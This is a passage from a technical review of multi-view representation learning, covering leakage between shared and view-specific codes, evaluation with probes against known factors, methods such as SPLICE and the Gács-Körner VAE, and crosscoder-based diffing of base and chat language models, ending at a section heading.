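Tonekaboni and colleagues report that models often put all the information in the view-specific codes. In their simulation, a classifier predicted the shared label with at least 99% accuracy from the view-specific codes of DRIM-U and APOLLO, two rivals of MultiLoReFT. Its accuracy from their shared codes was 100%, so testing only those codes would have made the separation look perfect. MultiLoReFT reduced the leakage but didn't remove it, with accuracies of 82% and 62% from its two view-specific codes.

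The second simulation is harder to interpret because it builds some view-specific factors partly from a shared one. A code that recovered those factors accurately would also reveal the shared label, which the evaluation would count as leakage.

Detecting the failure doesn't require known labels. If view A's view-specific code predicts view B better than the mean does, that code contains shared information. Wang and colleagues also measure *reconstruction gain*, the improvement when a decoder reconstructs held-out data from both codes together rather than from either one alone. On the cell images and their molecules, DisentangledSSL had gains of 0.59 and 0.15 in the proportion of variance explained, compared with at most 0.55 and 0.13 for the other methods. The gain is zero if the codes duplicate each other, but also if one of them is empty, so interpreting it requires checking how well each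 code reconstructs the data alone.

The remedies are to shrink the view-specific code or penalise its dependence on the other view more strongly. Learning the shared code first, as DisentangledSSL does, at least prevents the view-specific code from making the shared code unnecessary and so leaving it empty.

### Shortcuts in cross-view generation

Cross-view reconstruction can also fail to train the shared code. If the view-specific code given to the decoder contains the shared factors, the decoder can reconstruct the view without using the shared code.

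MMVAE+ (Palumbo, Daunhawer and Vogt, 2023) blocks this shortcut. When it reconstructs one view from another, it replaces the view-specific code with a random draw that carries no information about the sample. But it uses the real view-specific code when reconstructing a view from itself, so that code can still contain shared information. According to *Hölder++* (2026), MMVAE+ remains one of the leading methods of its kind.

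Zhang, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multimodal Generative Modeling*, show that separation can fail badly. In their test, each sample consists of five images of the same digit, each with its own background and with the digit in a randomly chosen quadrant. The digit is therefore shared, and the quadrant is view-specific.

IDMVAE adds two losses to MMVAE+. The first is a contrastive loss that makes the shared codes of different views agree. The second reduces redundancy by combining the shared code of one image with the view-specific code of another, decoding them into a new image, and encoding that image again. This second loss is low if the encoders recover the two original codes.

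| Model | Digit from shared code | Quadrant from shared code | Digit from view-specific code | Digit kept after replacing the shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| MMVAE+ | 38.2% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| IDMVAE | 98.3% | 27.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| IDMVAE without the contrastive loss | 11.1% | 26.7% | 35.6% | 92.6% |
| IDMVAE without the redundancy loss | 97.7% | 27.7% | 20.2% | 37.0% |

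For the last column, Zhang and colleagues replaced an image's shared code with a random one and checked whether the decoder still produced the original digit. With MMVAE+ it did 91.5% of the time, so the digit was coming from the view-specific code. A linear classifier identified the digit from that code only 34.1% of the time. Swapping codes can therefore reveal leakage that a linear classifier mostly misses.

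IDMVAE's results on photographs of birds with captions are less clear. Its shared code predicted the bird's category with 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for MMVAE+ and 67% for DisentangledSSL. But its view-specific codes also predicted the category with 32% accuracy, compared with 17% for DisentangledSSL and 12.5% for guessing. When the redundancy loss was removed, accuracy in predicting which way the bird faces fell from 59% to 50%, which is chance, for the shared code and rose from 68% to 79% for the view-specific code. These figures, from Zhang and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that the loss moves this information from the shared code to the view-specific one.

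The redundancy loss also can't detect the rotated displacement from the earlier test case. Any combination of a thickness s and a rotated displacement z′ decodes to a valid image, and encoding that image returns the same s and z′.

### An unused code

Without the contrastive loss, IDMVAE's shared code predicts both the digit and the quadrant at close to chance. The code is almost empty, unlike in the drowning failure, where it fills with view-specific information. Zhang and colleagues explain that the digit covers few pixels, so a model trained only to reconstruct the images need not encode it. In a variational autoencoder, the penalty for departing from the prior then favours an empty code. Setting β too high can also leave the shared code almost empty in DisentangledSSL.

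An empty code scores perfectly on every leakage measure because it has no information to leak. A better check is to swap the code between samples. If the reconstructions don't change, the decoder isn't using the code. The remedies are to lower the penalty on the code or to add a loss that the code can reduce only by carrying information, such as the contrastive loss in IDMVAE.

### Three or more views

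With M views, a factor can influence any of 2^M − 1 combinations of them, which is 7 for three views and 1,023 for ten. Theorems on partial sharing show that these factors can sometimes be recovered, but learning a separate code for every combination soon becomes impractical as M grows.

*RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) compares the views in pairs instead. For each view i and each other view j, the model learns one code for what i shares with j and another for what i contains that j doesn't. This takes 2M(M − 1) codes for M views, or 180 for ten views. With fewer than six views, there are more codes than combinations of views. One network per view produces all of that view's codes, so the number of networks grows only linearly with the number of views.

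A pairwise "unique" code can contain factors that the view shares with a third view. In the earlier patient example, inflammation affects the brain scan and the blood test but not the genetic test. It therefore belongs both in the code for what the scan shares with the blood test and in the code for what the scan has that the genetic test lacks. To find what is specific to the scan, one could treat its two "unique" codes as a pair of views and extract what they share.

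Rizou and colleagues train all the codes together, because two-step training for every pair would take a lot of computation. They prove that when the minimum necessary information point is attainable and the shared terms have enough weight, the two-step solution also maximises the joint objective. Joint training may not find that solution, since others may maximise the objective too. In simulations with known factors, RePercENT and one of three alternative architectures recovered all the codes, while the other two collapsed as the number of views grew.

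The results on real cancer data raise some doubt about the separation. Rizou and colleagues used the codes to predict which of ten cancer types a patient had. One code was meant to capture what the molecular data shared with the clinical records, and another what only the molecular data contained. Their accuracies were within 2 percentage points of each other for every cancer type. This could happen if the two codes held different but equally predictive information, or if they held the same information. The penalty on overlap covers only linear correlation, so it would be worth testing the codes for nonlinear dependence.

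MultiLoReFT's extension to three views has one code for what all the views share and one for each view alone, so it has no proper place for a factor that only two views share, such as inflammation. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to interpret such factors, and suggest adding codes for subsets of the views. In their three-view test, on video clips labelled by sentiment, prediction accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.8%, but the data had no known factors to check the separation against.

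### Diagnosing a failed separation

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Each view reconstructs well from its own codes, but neither predicts the other | View-specific variation fills the shared code, or the views share very little | Train the shared encoder only on cross-view reconstruction and see whether prediction improves |
| Cross-view prediction is good on training pairs but poor on new ones | The codes are too large, or the networks are memorising | Repeat with smaller codes, and with shuffled pairs |
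| Adding the shared code doesn't improve reconstruction from the view-specific code | The view-specific code has absorbed the shared factors, or the shared code is empty | Predict the other view from each code separately |
| Replacing the shared code leaves the shared content of a generated sample unchanged | The decoder takes that content from the view-specific code | Replace the view-specific code instead and see whether the content changes |
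| Leakage is zero, but a code predicts nothing | The code is unused | Exchange it between samples; lower its penalty |
| The shared code loses shared and view-specific information together as β rises | The views have no exact common part | Plot both against β and choose according to the intended use |
| Shared and view-specific codes predict a label equally well | The codes duplicate each other, or each has its own evidence about the label | Run a nonlinear dependence test between the codes |
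| With three or more views, a "view-specific" code predicts one of the other views | Some of the views share a factor | Compare every pair of views, then larger groups |

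## Testing recovery against known factors

The most direct test of a separation uses data whose true factors are known, usually because the data are simulated. A simple predictor, called a *probe*, is trained to predict each known factor from each code. If the separation is good, the probe scores high on the code that should contain the factor and at chance on the others.

For a continuous factor, the usual score is R², the proportion of the factor's variance that the probe explains on new samples. Always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0. For a factor with k equally common values, the usual score is accuracy, and guessing at random gives an expected accuracy of 1/k.

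### A two-by-two table of scores

View A at the recording stations was (s + z_A, z_A), where s has variance 1 and z_A has variance 9. Suppose that a model returns

shared code = s,  view-specific code = s + z_A/3.

The two terms of the view-specific code have equal variance, so each accounts for half of it. The R² scores are:

| | Shared factor s | View-specific factor z_A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | 1.00 | 0.00 |
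| View-specific code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both codes together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.50 for s in the second row is leakage. The score for z_A is only 0.50 because the view-specific code mixes z_A with s. The last row shows that the model kept all the information about the interference, since subtracting the shared code from the view-specific code leaves exactly z_A/3.

Reconstruction error can't reveal this leak, because a decoder that receives both codes reconstructs view A perfectly, just as it would from s and z_A. A model can also separate well but reconstruct badly. One that returns s and an empty view-specific code leaks nothing, but its squared error is 18.

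Downstream accuracy, or how well a classifier performs a task using the codes, isn't a reliable measure of separation either. As with Domain Separation Networks, a classifier given only the shared code can't detect a copy of s in the view-specific code. If the task depends on both s and z_A, a shared code contaminated with z_A will give higher accuracy than a clean one.

### Choosing the probe and the baseline

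The block-wise theorems guarantee only that a code is some invertible function of the true factors. If a linear probe recovers a factor poorly from its own code but a nonlinear probe recovers it well, the low linear score is therefore not a failure. A low score for a factor in a code that should exclude it is reassuring only if the probe is strong. In Tello Ayala and colleagues' experiment, a quadratic probe recovered most of a factor that a linear probe almost entirely missed.

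Even a very flexible regression can miss leakage. In the earlier four-value example, where the code was s² − 2.5, R² is 0. *Usable information* avoids this problem. It is the factor's entropy minus a classifier's average log loss on new samples. In the example, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. It is a lower bound on mutual information, since a better classifier might extract more, and it can be negative if the classifier overfits.

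When view-specific factors depend on shared ones, the right baseline for predicting them from the shared code is the score of a probe trained on the true shared factors, not chance. For example, if a microphone's distortion is z_A = s + n, where s is the shared factor and n is independent noise of equal variance, then a perfect shared code predicts z_A with an R² of 0.5.

Testing against known factors also detects the rotated displacement, which none of the unsupervised checks could detect. If the thickness s is a standard Gaussian and the model rotates each displacement by s radians, the best prediction of the true displacement from the rotated one has an R² of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Predicting the true displacement from both codes gives an R² of 1.00.

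### How SPLICE works

SPLICE, the method by Koukuntla and colleagues, combines crossed reconstruction with a penalty on leakage. It has four encoders, two for each view:

ẑ_A = F_A(x_A),  ŝ_A→B = F_A→B(x_A),
ẑ_B = F_B(x_B),  ŝ_B→A = F_B→A(x_B).

Two decoders reconstruct the views, and each takes its shared code from the other view:

x̂_A = G_A(ŝ_B→A, ẑ_A),  x̂_B = G_B(ŝ_A→B, ẑ_B).

Crossed reconstruction doesn't keep s out of ẑ_A, so SPLICE adds two *measurement networks*. One predicts all of view B from ẑ_A, and the other predicts all of view A from ẑ_B. This is a form of predictability minimisation, except that the encoders minimise the variance of the predictions instead of maximising their error.

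If ẑ_A has no information about view B, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of view B. This prediction is the same for every sample, so its variance is zero. Minimising the variance is safer than maximising the error because variance can't fall below zero, while an encoder can keep increasing the error by misleading the current predictor without removing information.

Each training iteration has three steps:

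1. Take one gradient step on the encoders and decoders to reduce the reconstruction error.
2. Take one gradient step on the view-specific encoders to reduce the variance of the measurement networks' predictions.
3. Hold the encoders fixed and take five gradient steps on the measurement networks to improve their predictions.

The measurement networks are as wide and deep as the decoders. At regular intervals, SPLICE restarts them from scratch and trains them for 1,000 steps, so that they don't stay stuck in a poor solution that would hide a leak.

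Zero variance guarantees only that the average of view B is the same for every value of ẑ_A. This property, which Koukuntla and colleagues call *first-order independence*, is stronger than zero correlation but weaker than full independence. If view B were just s, a code of s² − 2.5 would satisfy it. But if view B also had a measurement that responded to the size of s, the average of that measurement would change with the code, and a good measurement network would detect the change. Images and neural recordings have hundreds of measurements, so a leak is unlikely to leave all their averages unchanged. This may be why first-order independence seemed sufficient in Koukuntla and colleagues' experiments. They recommend checking for higher-order dependence in new applications.

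### Preserving distances

After this training, the codes may be well separated but bent into shapes that are hard to read. SPLICE therefore has a second stage, which works as follows for the view-specific code of view A:

1. Fix the shared code at the value of one randomly chosen sample. Decode it together with the view-specific code of every sample, which gives observations that differ only in their view-specific factors.
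2. Link each of these observations to its nearest neighbours, and find the shortest path through the links between each pair. The length of this path approximates the *geodesic distance*, which is the distance along the surface that the observations form.
3. Retrain the whole model with an extra loss that penalises differences between the geodesic distances and the straight-line distances between the codes.

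The same procedure applies to the other codes. If the observations form a flat sheet, distances along the sheet can match straight-line distances exactly, which determines the code up to shifts, rotations and reflections. If they form a loop, as rotated digits do, the match can only be approximate, because opposite points on a circle are about 1.57 times as far apart along the circle as in a straight line.

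The second stage can't repair a bad separation, because it uses the first stage's codes to select observations that differ only in one kind of factor. It also can't rule out the rotated displacement, because at a fixed thickness the model rotates every displacement by the same angle, which leaves all distances unchanged.

### Rotated digits

Koukuntla and colleagues tested SPLICE on the digits and randomly rotated copies described at the start. They gave it 30 shared coordinates and two view-specific coordinates for the rotated view, since an angle needs two. The upright view had no view-specific coordinates.

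The view-specific code was scored by rotating test digits through a full circle in one-degree steps and comparing the code's variance within 5-degree windows with its overall variance. The rotation angle explained 95.8% of the variance for SPLICE. It explained 83.7% for DMVAE, a variational autoencoder with shared and view-specific codes, and 28.4% for the method Lyu and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*.

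The remaining variance could be information about the digit or noise, so these percentages don't measure leakage directly. DMVAE's prior favours codes that fill a disc rather than a ring, so distance from the centre of the disc lowers its percentage whether or not that distance is related to the digit. Predicting the digit from the view-specific code would test for leakage directly, but the paper shows only a plot of SPLICE's code coloured by digit.

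The comparison with Lyu and colleagues' method is also weak because Koukuntla and colleagues ran it with the settings from its original paper, which used different data. For DMVAE and the other baselines, they searched over learning rates, weight penalties and batch sizes. They report no such search for SPLICE, so DMVAE is the fairer comparison.

Before computing the percentages, they also corrected for each digit's tilt by shifting its curve of code against angle to line up with that of a reference digit. This is reasonable, because the original lean can't be determined from the rotated image. But the correction would also hide an arbitrary offset that depends on the digit's shape. Because the angle is uniform over the circle, adding any function of the shape to it leaves it independent of the shape. This is the circular version of the rotated displacement.

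Swapping codes does test for such an offset. Koukuntla and colleagues combined the shared code of a 7 with the view-specific codes of other rotated digits. If each digit had an arbitrary offset, the 7 would be turned by the difference between two offsets. SPLICE produced the 7 at the correct angle each time, while DMVAE sometimes produced it at the wrong angle and Lyu and colleagues' method gave poor images.

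SPLICE's advantage was in the view-specific code. A linear classifier identified the digit about as well from SPLICE's shared code as from the shared codes of the best competing methods, including deep CCA, which does not estimate view-specific factors.

### Simulated neurons

The second test simulated two visual areas of the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus with 400 neurons and the primary visual cortex with 800. On each of 18,900 trials, both areas responded to a vertical bar of light, whose horizontal and vertical positions were the two shared factors. Each area also responded to a view-specific factor, the position of its own virtual animal on a track, and the two animals' positions were independent. Koukuntla and colleagues made the variance of the view-specific responses six times that of the shared ones.

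As the number of shared coordinates increased, SPLICE's reconstruction stopped improving at two, the correct number. Reduced rank regression, a linear method that neuroscientists often use to relate brain areas, stopped improving at 70 according to the figure caption and at about 75 according to the text.

The regression gives a larger figure because it counts the linear directions needed to capture the responses, rather than the factors behind them. Each simulated neuron responds when the bar is in its own small part of the visual field and hardly at all elsewhere. No weighted sum of the bar's two coordinates can reproduce this, so a linear method needs a separate direction for each of many response patterns.

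Finding two coordinates doesn't prove that they contain the right information, so Koukuntla and colleagues plotted the shared code and coloured it by the true position of the bar. The plot was hard to interpret after the first stage, but after the second the trials formed a flat sheet that matched the visual field. Reconstruction was equally good after both stages, so the reconstruction error didn't reflect this improvement. On the same data, deep CCA distorted the vertical position and lost most of the horizontal position.

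### Factors that depend on each other

In both tests, the factors were independent by design. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped that condition. They simulated five content variables, which were the same in both views, and five style variables, each of which changed between the views with some probability. A random invertible network turned these variables into observations. They used contrastive learning to train an encoder with five outputs, then used a nonlinear probe to predict content and style from those outputs.

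Daunhawer and colleagues extended the simulation to views of different types, with a different network for each view and extra variables that influenced only one view. The R² scores below are for style variables that change with a probability of 0.75:

| Dependence among the factors | Content, same network | Style, same network | Content, different networks | Style, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
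| None | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Style depends on content, and both of the above | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The variables that influenced only one view scored 0.00 in every case. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' version, content also scored at least 0.97 with a linear probe, which is better than their theorem guarantees.

Dependence between content and style accounts for most or all of the high style scores in the last row, which look like the worst leakage in the table. Each style variable is a random weighted sum of the five content variables plus noise, so even a perfect content code would predict style well. If the content variables are independent with variance 1, and the weights and noise are standard Gaussians, then content explains about 78% of the variance of style on average. When Daunhawer and colleagues reran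 the same-network simulation with only this kind of dependence, style scored 0.79. With different networks, it scored 0.87. The baseline varies by about 0.05 between draws of the weights, so interpreting the 0.87 would require the baseline for the weights they used.

The lower scores in the middle row measure the real leakage, because content and style are independent there and a content code without style would score 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that when the content variables are correlated, about three coordinates are enough to encode nearly all of their variation, and the encoder uses the spare ones for style. They also found that a code with more coordinates than content variables contains some style even when the factors are independent. Daunhawer and colleagues suggest shrinking the code until only the content fits.

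### Rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues then built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. They recorded the object's class, position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. The object's properties depend on its class and in some cases on the surroundings. For instance, a hare tends to match the colours around it.

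They made the second image of each pair either by changing some of the factors and rendering the scene again, or by altering the image itself. The encoder had eight outputs in every case. The scores are accuracy for the class, where chance is 0.14, and R² for everything else:

| Difference between the images | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
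|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Rotations changed | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

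Rotation scores almost the same in the first three rows, although it was shared in two of them and view-specific in the third. Under the published rules for generating the scenes, class alone explains about 27% of the variance in rotation if the seven classes are equally common. The score of 0.28 when rotation changed is therefore what a perfect separation would give. The score of 0.30 when only the hues changed is a failure, because rotation was shared and the encoder kept almost nothing about it beyond what class predicts. The probe didn't cause this low score, since rotation scored 0.74 in the condition with large crops and distorted colours.

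Spotlight hue was also shared when only positions or rotations changed, but it scored 0.00 both times. Object position averaged 0.59 when the hues changed, with scores of 0.81 on two axes and 0.15 on the third. The encoder removed the factors that changed, as the theorem predicts, but it didn't keep all the factors that stayed the same. This fits the weakness of contrastive learning described earlier, since class, background hue and part of the position may be enough to identify the right partner.

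The same problem is extreme with small crops. The encoder learned the background hue perfectly and nothing else, because a small crop nearly always includes some background, and the background's hue is enough to match the pair. Cropping leaves class equally unchanged, but class scored at chance.

Combining small crops with distorted colours raised the accuracy for class to 1.00, but the spotlight's position, which is independent of class, also had an R² of 0.93. This contradicts von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that the combination isolates class as the only content.

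### Images with captions

Daunhawer and colleagues adapted these scenes to pairs of images and captions. The object's shape and its horizontal and vertical position affect both. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour affect only the image, and the choice among five phrasings affects only the caption. The object's colour is partly shared, because the caption names it using a palette chosen at random from three.

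Shape and position scored well when the code had at least three or four coordinates, and the code mostly left out the factors specific to the image. Larger codes also contained the object's colour. Some colour information is unavoidable, because the object's horizontal position determines which third of the colour range its hue comes from. A code that captured position but had no other information about colour could therefore reach an R² of 0.89 for hue.

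The phrasing of the caption was a clearer failure. Probes identified it with 48% to 80% accuracy, where chance is 20%, although nothing in the image depends on it. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since their theorem assumes continuous factors. But in their simulations, discrete view-specific factors stayed at chance when content was continuous. Leakage appeared when content had only a few discrete values and style was continuous. The shape and position described in the captions are also discrete, so the shared factors may be the cause rather than the phrasing.

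In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao and colleagues repeated the tests on rendered scenes and on image–caption pairs, adding a second image to each pair, and got similar scores. This suggests that the results are reproducible, but the check isn't independent because von Kügelgen also co-wrote that paper.

### The Gács-Körner variational autoencoder

Contrastive methods leave the view-specific row of the score table empty. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) fills in both rows. Its training loss is based on Gács and Körner's requirement that each view alone must determine the shared variable. An encoder for each view returns a distribution over shared codes, and the loss penalises any difference between the two distributions.

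To keep shared information out of the view-specific codes, the model penalizes those codes more heavily for departing from the prior. The penalty has a weight of 10 for view-specific coordinates and 0.1 for shared ones, so information that both views contain incurs a much smaller penalty in the shared code. During training, the decoders receive the shared code from one of the two encoders at random, so that code can't depend on seeing both views at once.

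Their main test used pairs of images of simple 3D shapes. The two images had the same scale, shape and viewing angle, but independent floor, wall and object colours. The scores are usable information in bits:

| Factor | Entropy | Shared code | View-specific code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor hue | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall hue | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object hue | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Scale | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
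| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

This separation is very good, but Kleinman and colleagues overstate it when they call it perfect. The shared code has no detectable leakage, but the view-specific code contains 0.37 bits of usable information about shape, nearly a fifth of the total. Usable information is a lower bound, so the true amount could be higher.

In a second test, the views showed flat figures with the same shape, scale and orientation but independent positions. Each factor was again mainly in the right code, but recovery was less complete. The view-specific code contained about 3.6 of the 5 bits for each coordinate of position, and the shared code contained 2.9 of the 5.3 bits for orientation. No method can recover all of the orientation, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The probe may also account for part of the gap, since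 it had only 8,000 training samples to learn up to 40 values. When predicting orientation from the view-specific code, it scored −0.5 bits, which is worse than guessing, so this result can't rule out a small leak of orientation into that code.

In these tests, Kleinman and colleagues set the number of coordinates to the true number of factors, which nobody would know in practice. A run with more coordinates than factors gave a similar separation when they raised the weight on the view-specific code from 10 to 100.

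They also tested view-specific factors that depended on each other. The value of a factor in the first image restricted the same factor in the second image to half of its usual values. They report that the model still encoded these factors in the view-specific codes. Whether this is correct depends on how they chose the halves. If the halves don't overlap, either image is enough to identify which half was in use, so that one bit is shared under Gács and Körner's definition.

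Finally, they compared their model with contrastive learning on pairs of different handwritten images of the same digit, each with its own rotation of up to 45 degrees. Both methods encoded which digit it was, but only their model encoded the rotation. Its view-specific code also captured line thickness, which is correct because the two images are different drawings. Thickness was shared when Koukuntla and colleagues paired an image with a rotated copy of itself.

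### How well the scores carry over to real data

Researchers usually choose simulations that suit their method. Most of the tests use independent factors, exact sharing and invertible views, which are the conditions under which the theorems hold. Results can be much worse when one condition fails, as the rendered scenes show. Changing the factors and rendering the scene again always preserved the class, with an accuracy of 1.00. Altering the image with a single common technique, which is closer to what practitioners do, gave an accuracy of at most 0.42.

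Authors also tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the rival methods they test against. The 2026 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Tonekaboni and colleagues, described earlier, are useful because they found severe leakage in other people's methods. But neither comparison is neutral, because both groups were presenting a method of their own. A stronger test would have people with no stake in any of the methods choose the data and tune every method equally.

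Most real data with recorded factors come from controlled settings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated their experiment on more than a million photographs of objects that a robotic arm had moved to known positions. They report a trend similar to the one in rendered scenes, with some caveats. The photographs test whether a method works with real cameras and lighting, but an experimenter still chose and varied the factors.

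In most real data, researchers know at most a few of the factors. Koukuntla and colleagues applied SPLICE to recordings from 96 neurons in the hippocampus and 348 in the prefrontal cortex of mice in a virtual maze. Reconstruction stopped improving at two shared coordinates, compared with about 12 for reduced rank regression, and the shared code followed the animal's position in the maze. This is plausible, since both regions contain neurons that respond to place. But what the mice saw and how fast they ran may also have changed with position, in which case a code for either would follow position too.

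A researcher could create known factors in such data by adding one weak simulated signal to both recordings and another to only one of them, and then check whether each ends up in the right code. The noise and the other factors would still be real. Success would show that the method can separate signals of that strength and form from that background, but not that it had separated the brain's own signals correctly, since these may mix in ways that the added ones don't.

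## Separating shared from specific features in a network's activations

Trained networks are much easier to record than brains, because researchers can read every activation exactly for any input they choose. They can also give two networks the same input, and the two sets of activations are then two views of that input.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper*, compared a *base model*, trained only to predict text, with the *chat model* that its developers made from it by further training, or *fine-tuning*. They ran each prompt through both models and, for each token (a word or part of a word), took a vector of activations from each model's middle layer. When two models split text into different tokens, researchers first have to match the tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

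Strict definitions of "shared" are not much use here, because both vectors are functions of the same text, with no noise of their own. If each vector determined the text, each would also determine the other, and everything would be shared under Gács and Körner's definition. Real activations keep much of the text, though not all of it. If a chat model represents that a request is harmful and the base model doesn't, the base model's activations may still contain the words from which one could work it out. The methods below therefore test whether each network represents a feature explicitly, as a direction in its activations. A feature is *exclusive* if only one network represents it this way.

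### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, write it as

z = Π(Wᵀ(x − b₀) + b),  x̂ = Dz + b₀.

Each column of D is the direction of one *feature*, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. The function Π sets most activations to zero, and b and b₀ are learned constants. Training minimises

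‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z),

where R(z) is a penalty on active features. A common choice is the sum of the activations, called an *L1 penalty*.

The dictionary usually has many more features than x has coordinates. In one comparison described below, the vector from each model has 2,304 coordinates, and the dictionary has 73,728 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Without the limit on active features, infinitely many codes would reconstruct x perfectly. The method therefore assumes that networks represent concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are active at once. Costa and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't fit every concept, and that ordinary sparse autoencoders don't faithfully capture concepts arranged in a hierarchy.

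### Crosscoders

Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each network gives two dictionaries, with no record of which features correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder*, which has one dictionary for both networks. It computes a joint code from both vectors:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · x_A + eᵢᴮ · x_B + bᵢ),

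where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a single activation fᵢ but a separate decoder direction in each network:

x̂_A = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + b_A,  x̂_B = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + b_B.

The loss is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder norms. Otherwise the crosscoder could avoid it by making the activations tiny and the decoders large.

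If only network A represents a feature, a decoder direction in B doesn't reduce the error, so the penalty shrinks it toward zero. The *relative decoder norm* uses this to label features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it as

‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖),

while Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

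½ [1 + (‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)].

Both formulas equal 1 when only A's decoder is nonzero, 0 when only B's is, and ½ when the norms are equal, but they differ in between. For decoder norms of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, the first formula gives 0.90 and the second gives ½(1 + 0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.94. Minder and colleagues use the second formula and label a feature exclusive to A if the value is at least 0.9, as in this example, and exclusive to B if it is at most 0.1. Either label requires one norm to be at least five times the other. They label a feature shared if the value is between 0.4 and 0.6.

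The label also depends on the overall size of each network's activations. If A's activations are twice as large as B's, a feature that both networks represent equally has norms in the ratio 2 to 1, and the second formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. Scaling both networks' activations to the same average size first avoids this.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms in the two models formed three distinct clusters, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way. They couldn't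 readily interpret most of the exclusive features and presented the work as preliminary.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can produce the same clear clusters from features that both models represent, and described two ways this can happen.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a decoder direction that is needed to reconstruct a network's activations. Suppose a concept appears along the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.25 in the base model's, and the feature's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present. For a true strength c, training the crosscoder minimises (c − u)² + λu over the decoder norm u, which gives u = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the norms are 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The crosscoder's relative norm is therefore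 1, which marks the feature as exclusive to the chat model, but the correct value by the second formula is 0.875, which is below the cut-off for an exclusive feature.

This happens because the loss adds the two norms, so it pushes the smaller one down just as strongly when it is close to zero. If the penalty used the norm of the two decoder vectors joined into one, √(‖dᴬ‖² + ‖dᴮ‖²), it would shrink both by the same proportion and leave the ratio of 4 to 1 unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it helps reveal features specific to one model.

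In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two exclusive ones. Suppose a shared feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 1 in each model. Its sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. Two features with the same activation, one writing only to the chat model and the other only to the base model, have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore no lower for the single shared feature, even though it is the correct description. Splitting is especially useful when the concept is sometimes active in only one model, because the two features can activate separately.

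Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their L1 crosscoder, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose cosine similarity was above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts the same way but use them at different times.

Decoupling might also explain a pattern in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and the interpretable exclusive features were active in similar contexts. This symmetry in numbers appeared in a simulation where both networks had the same features but activated some of them at different times, and not in a simulation with separate sets of shared and exclusive features. The symmetry isn't universal,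 since Kissane and colleagues found 265 chat-only features and 98 base-only ones with their crosscoder.

### Latent scaling

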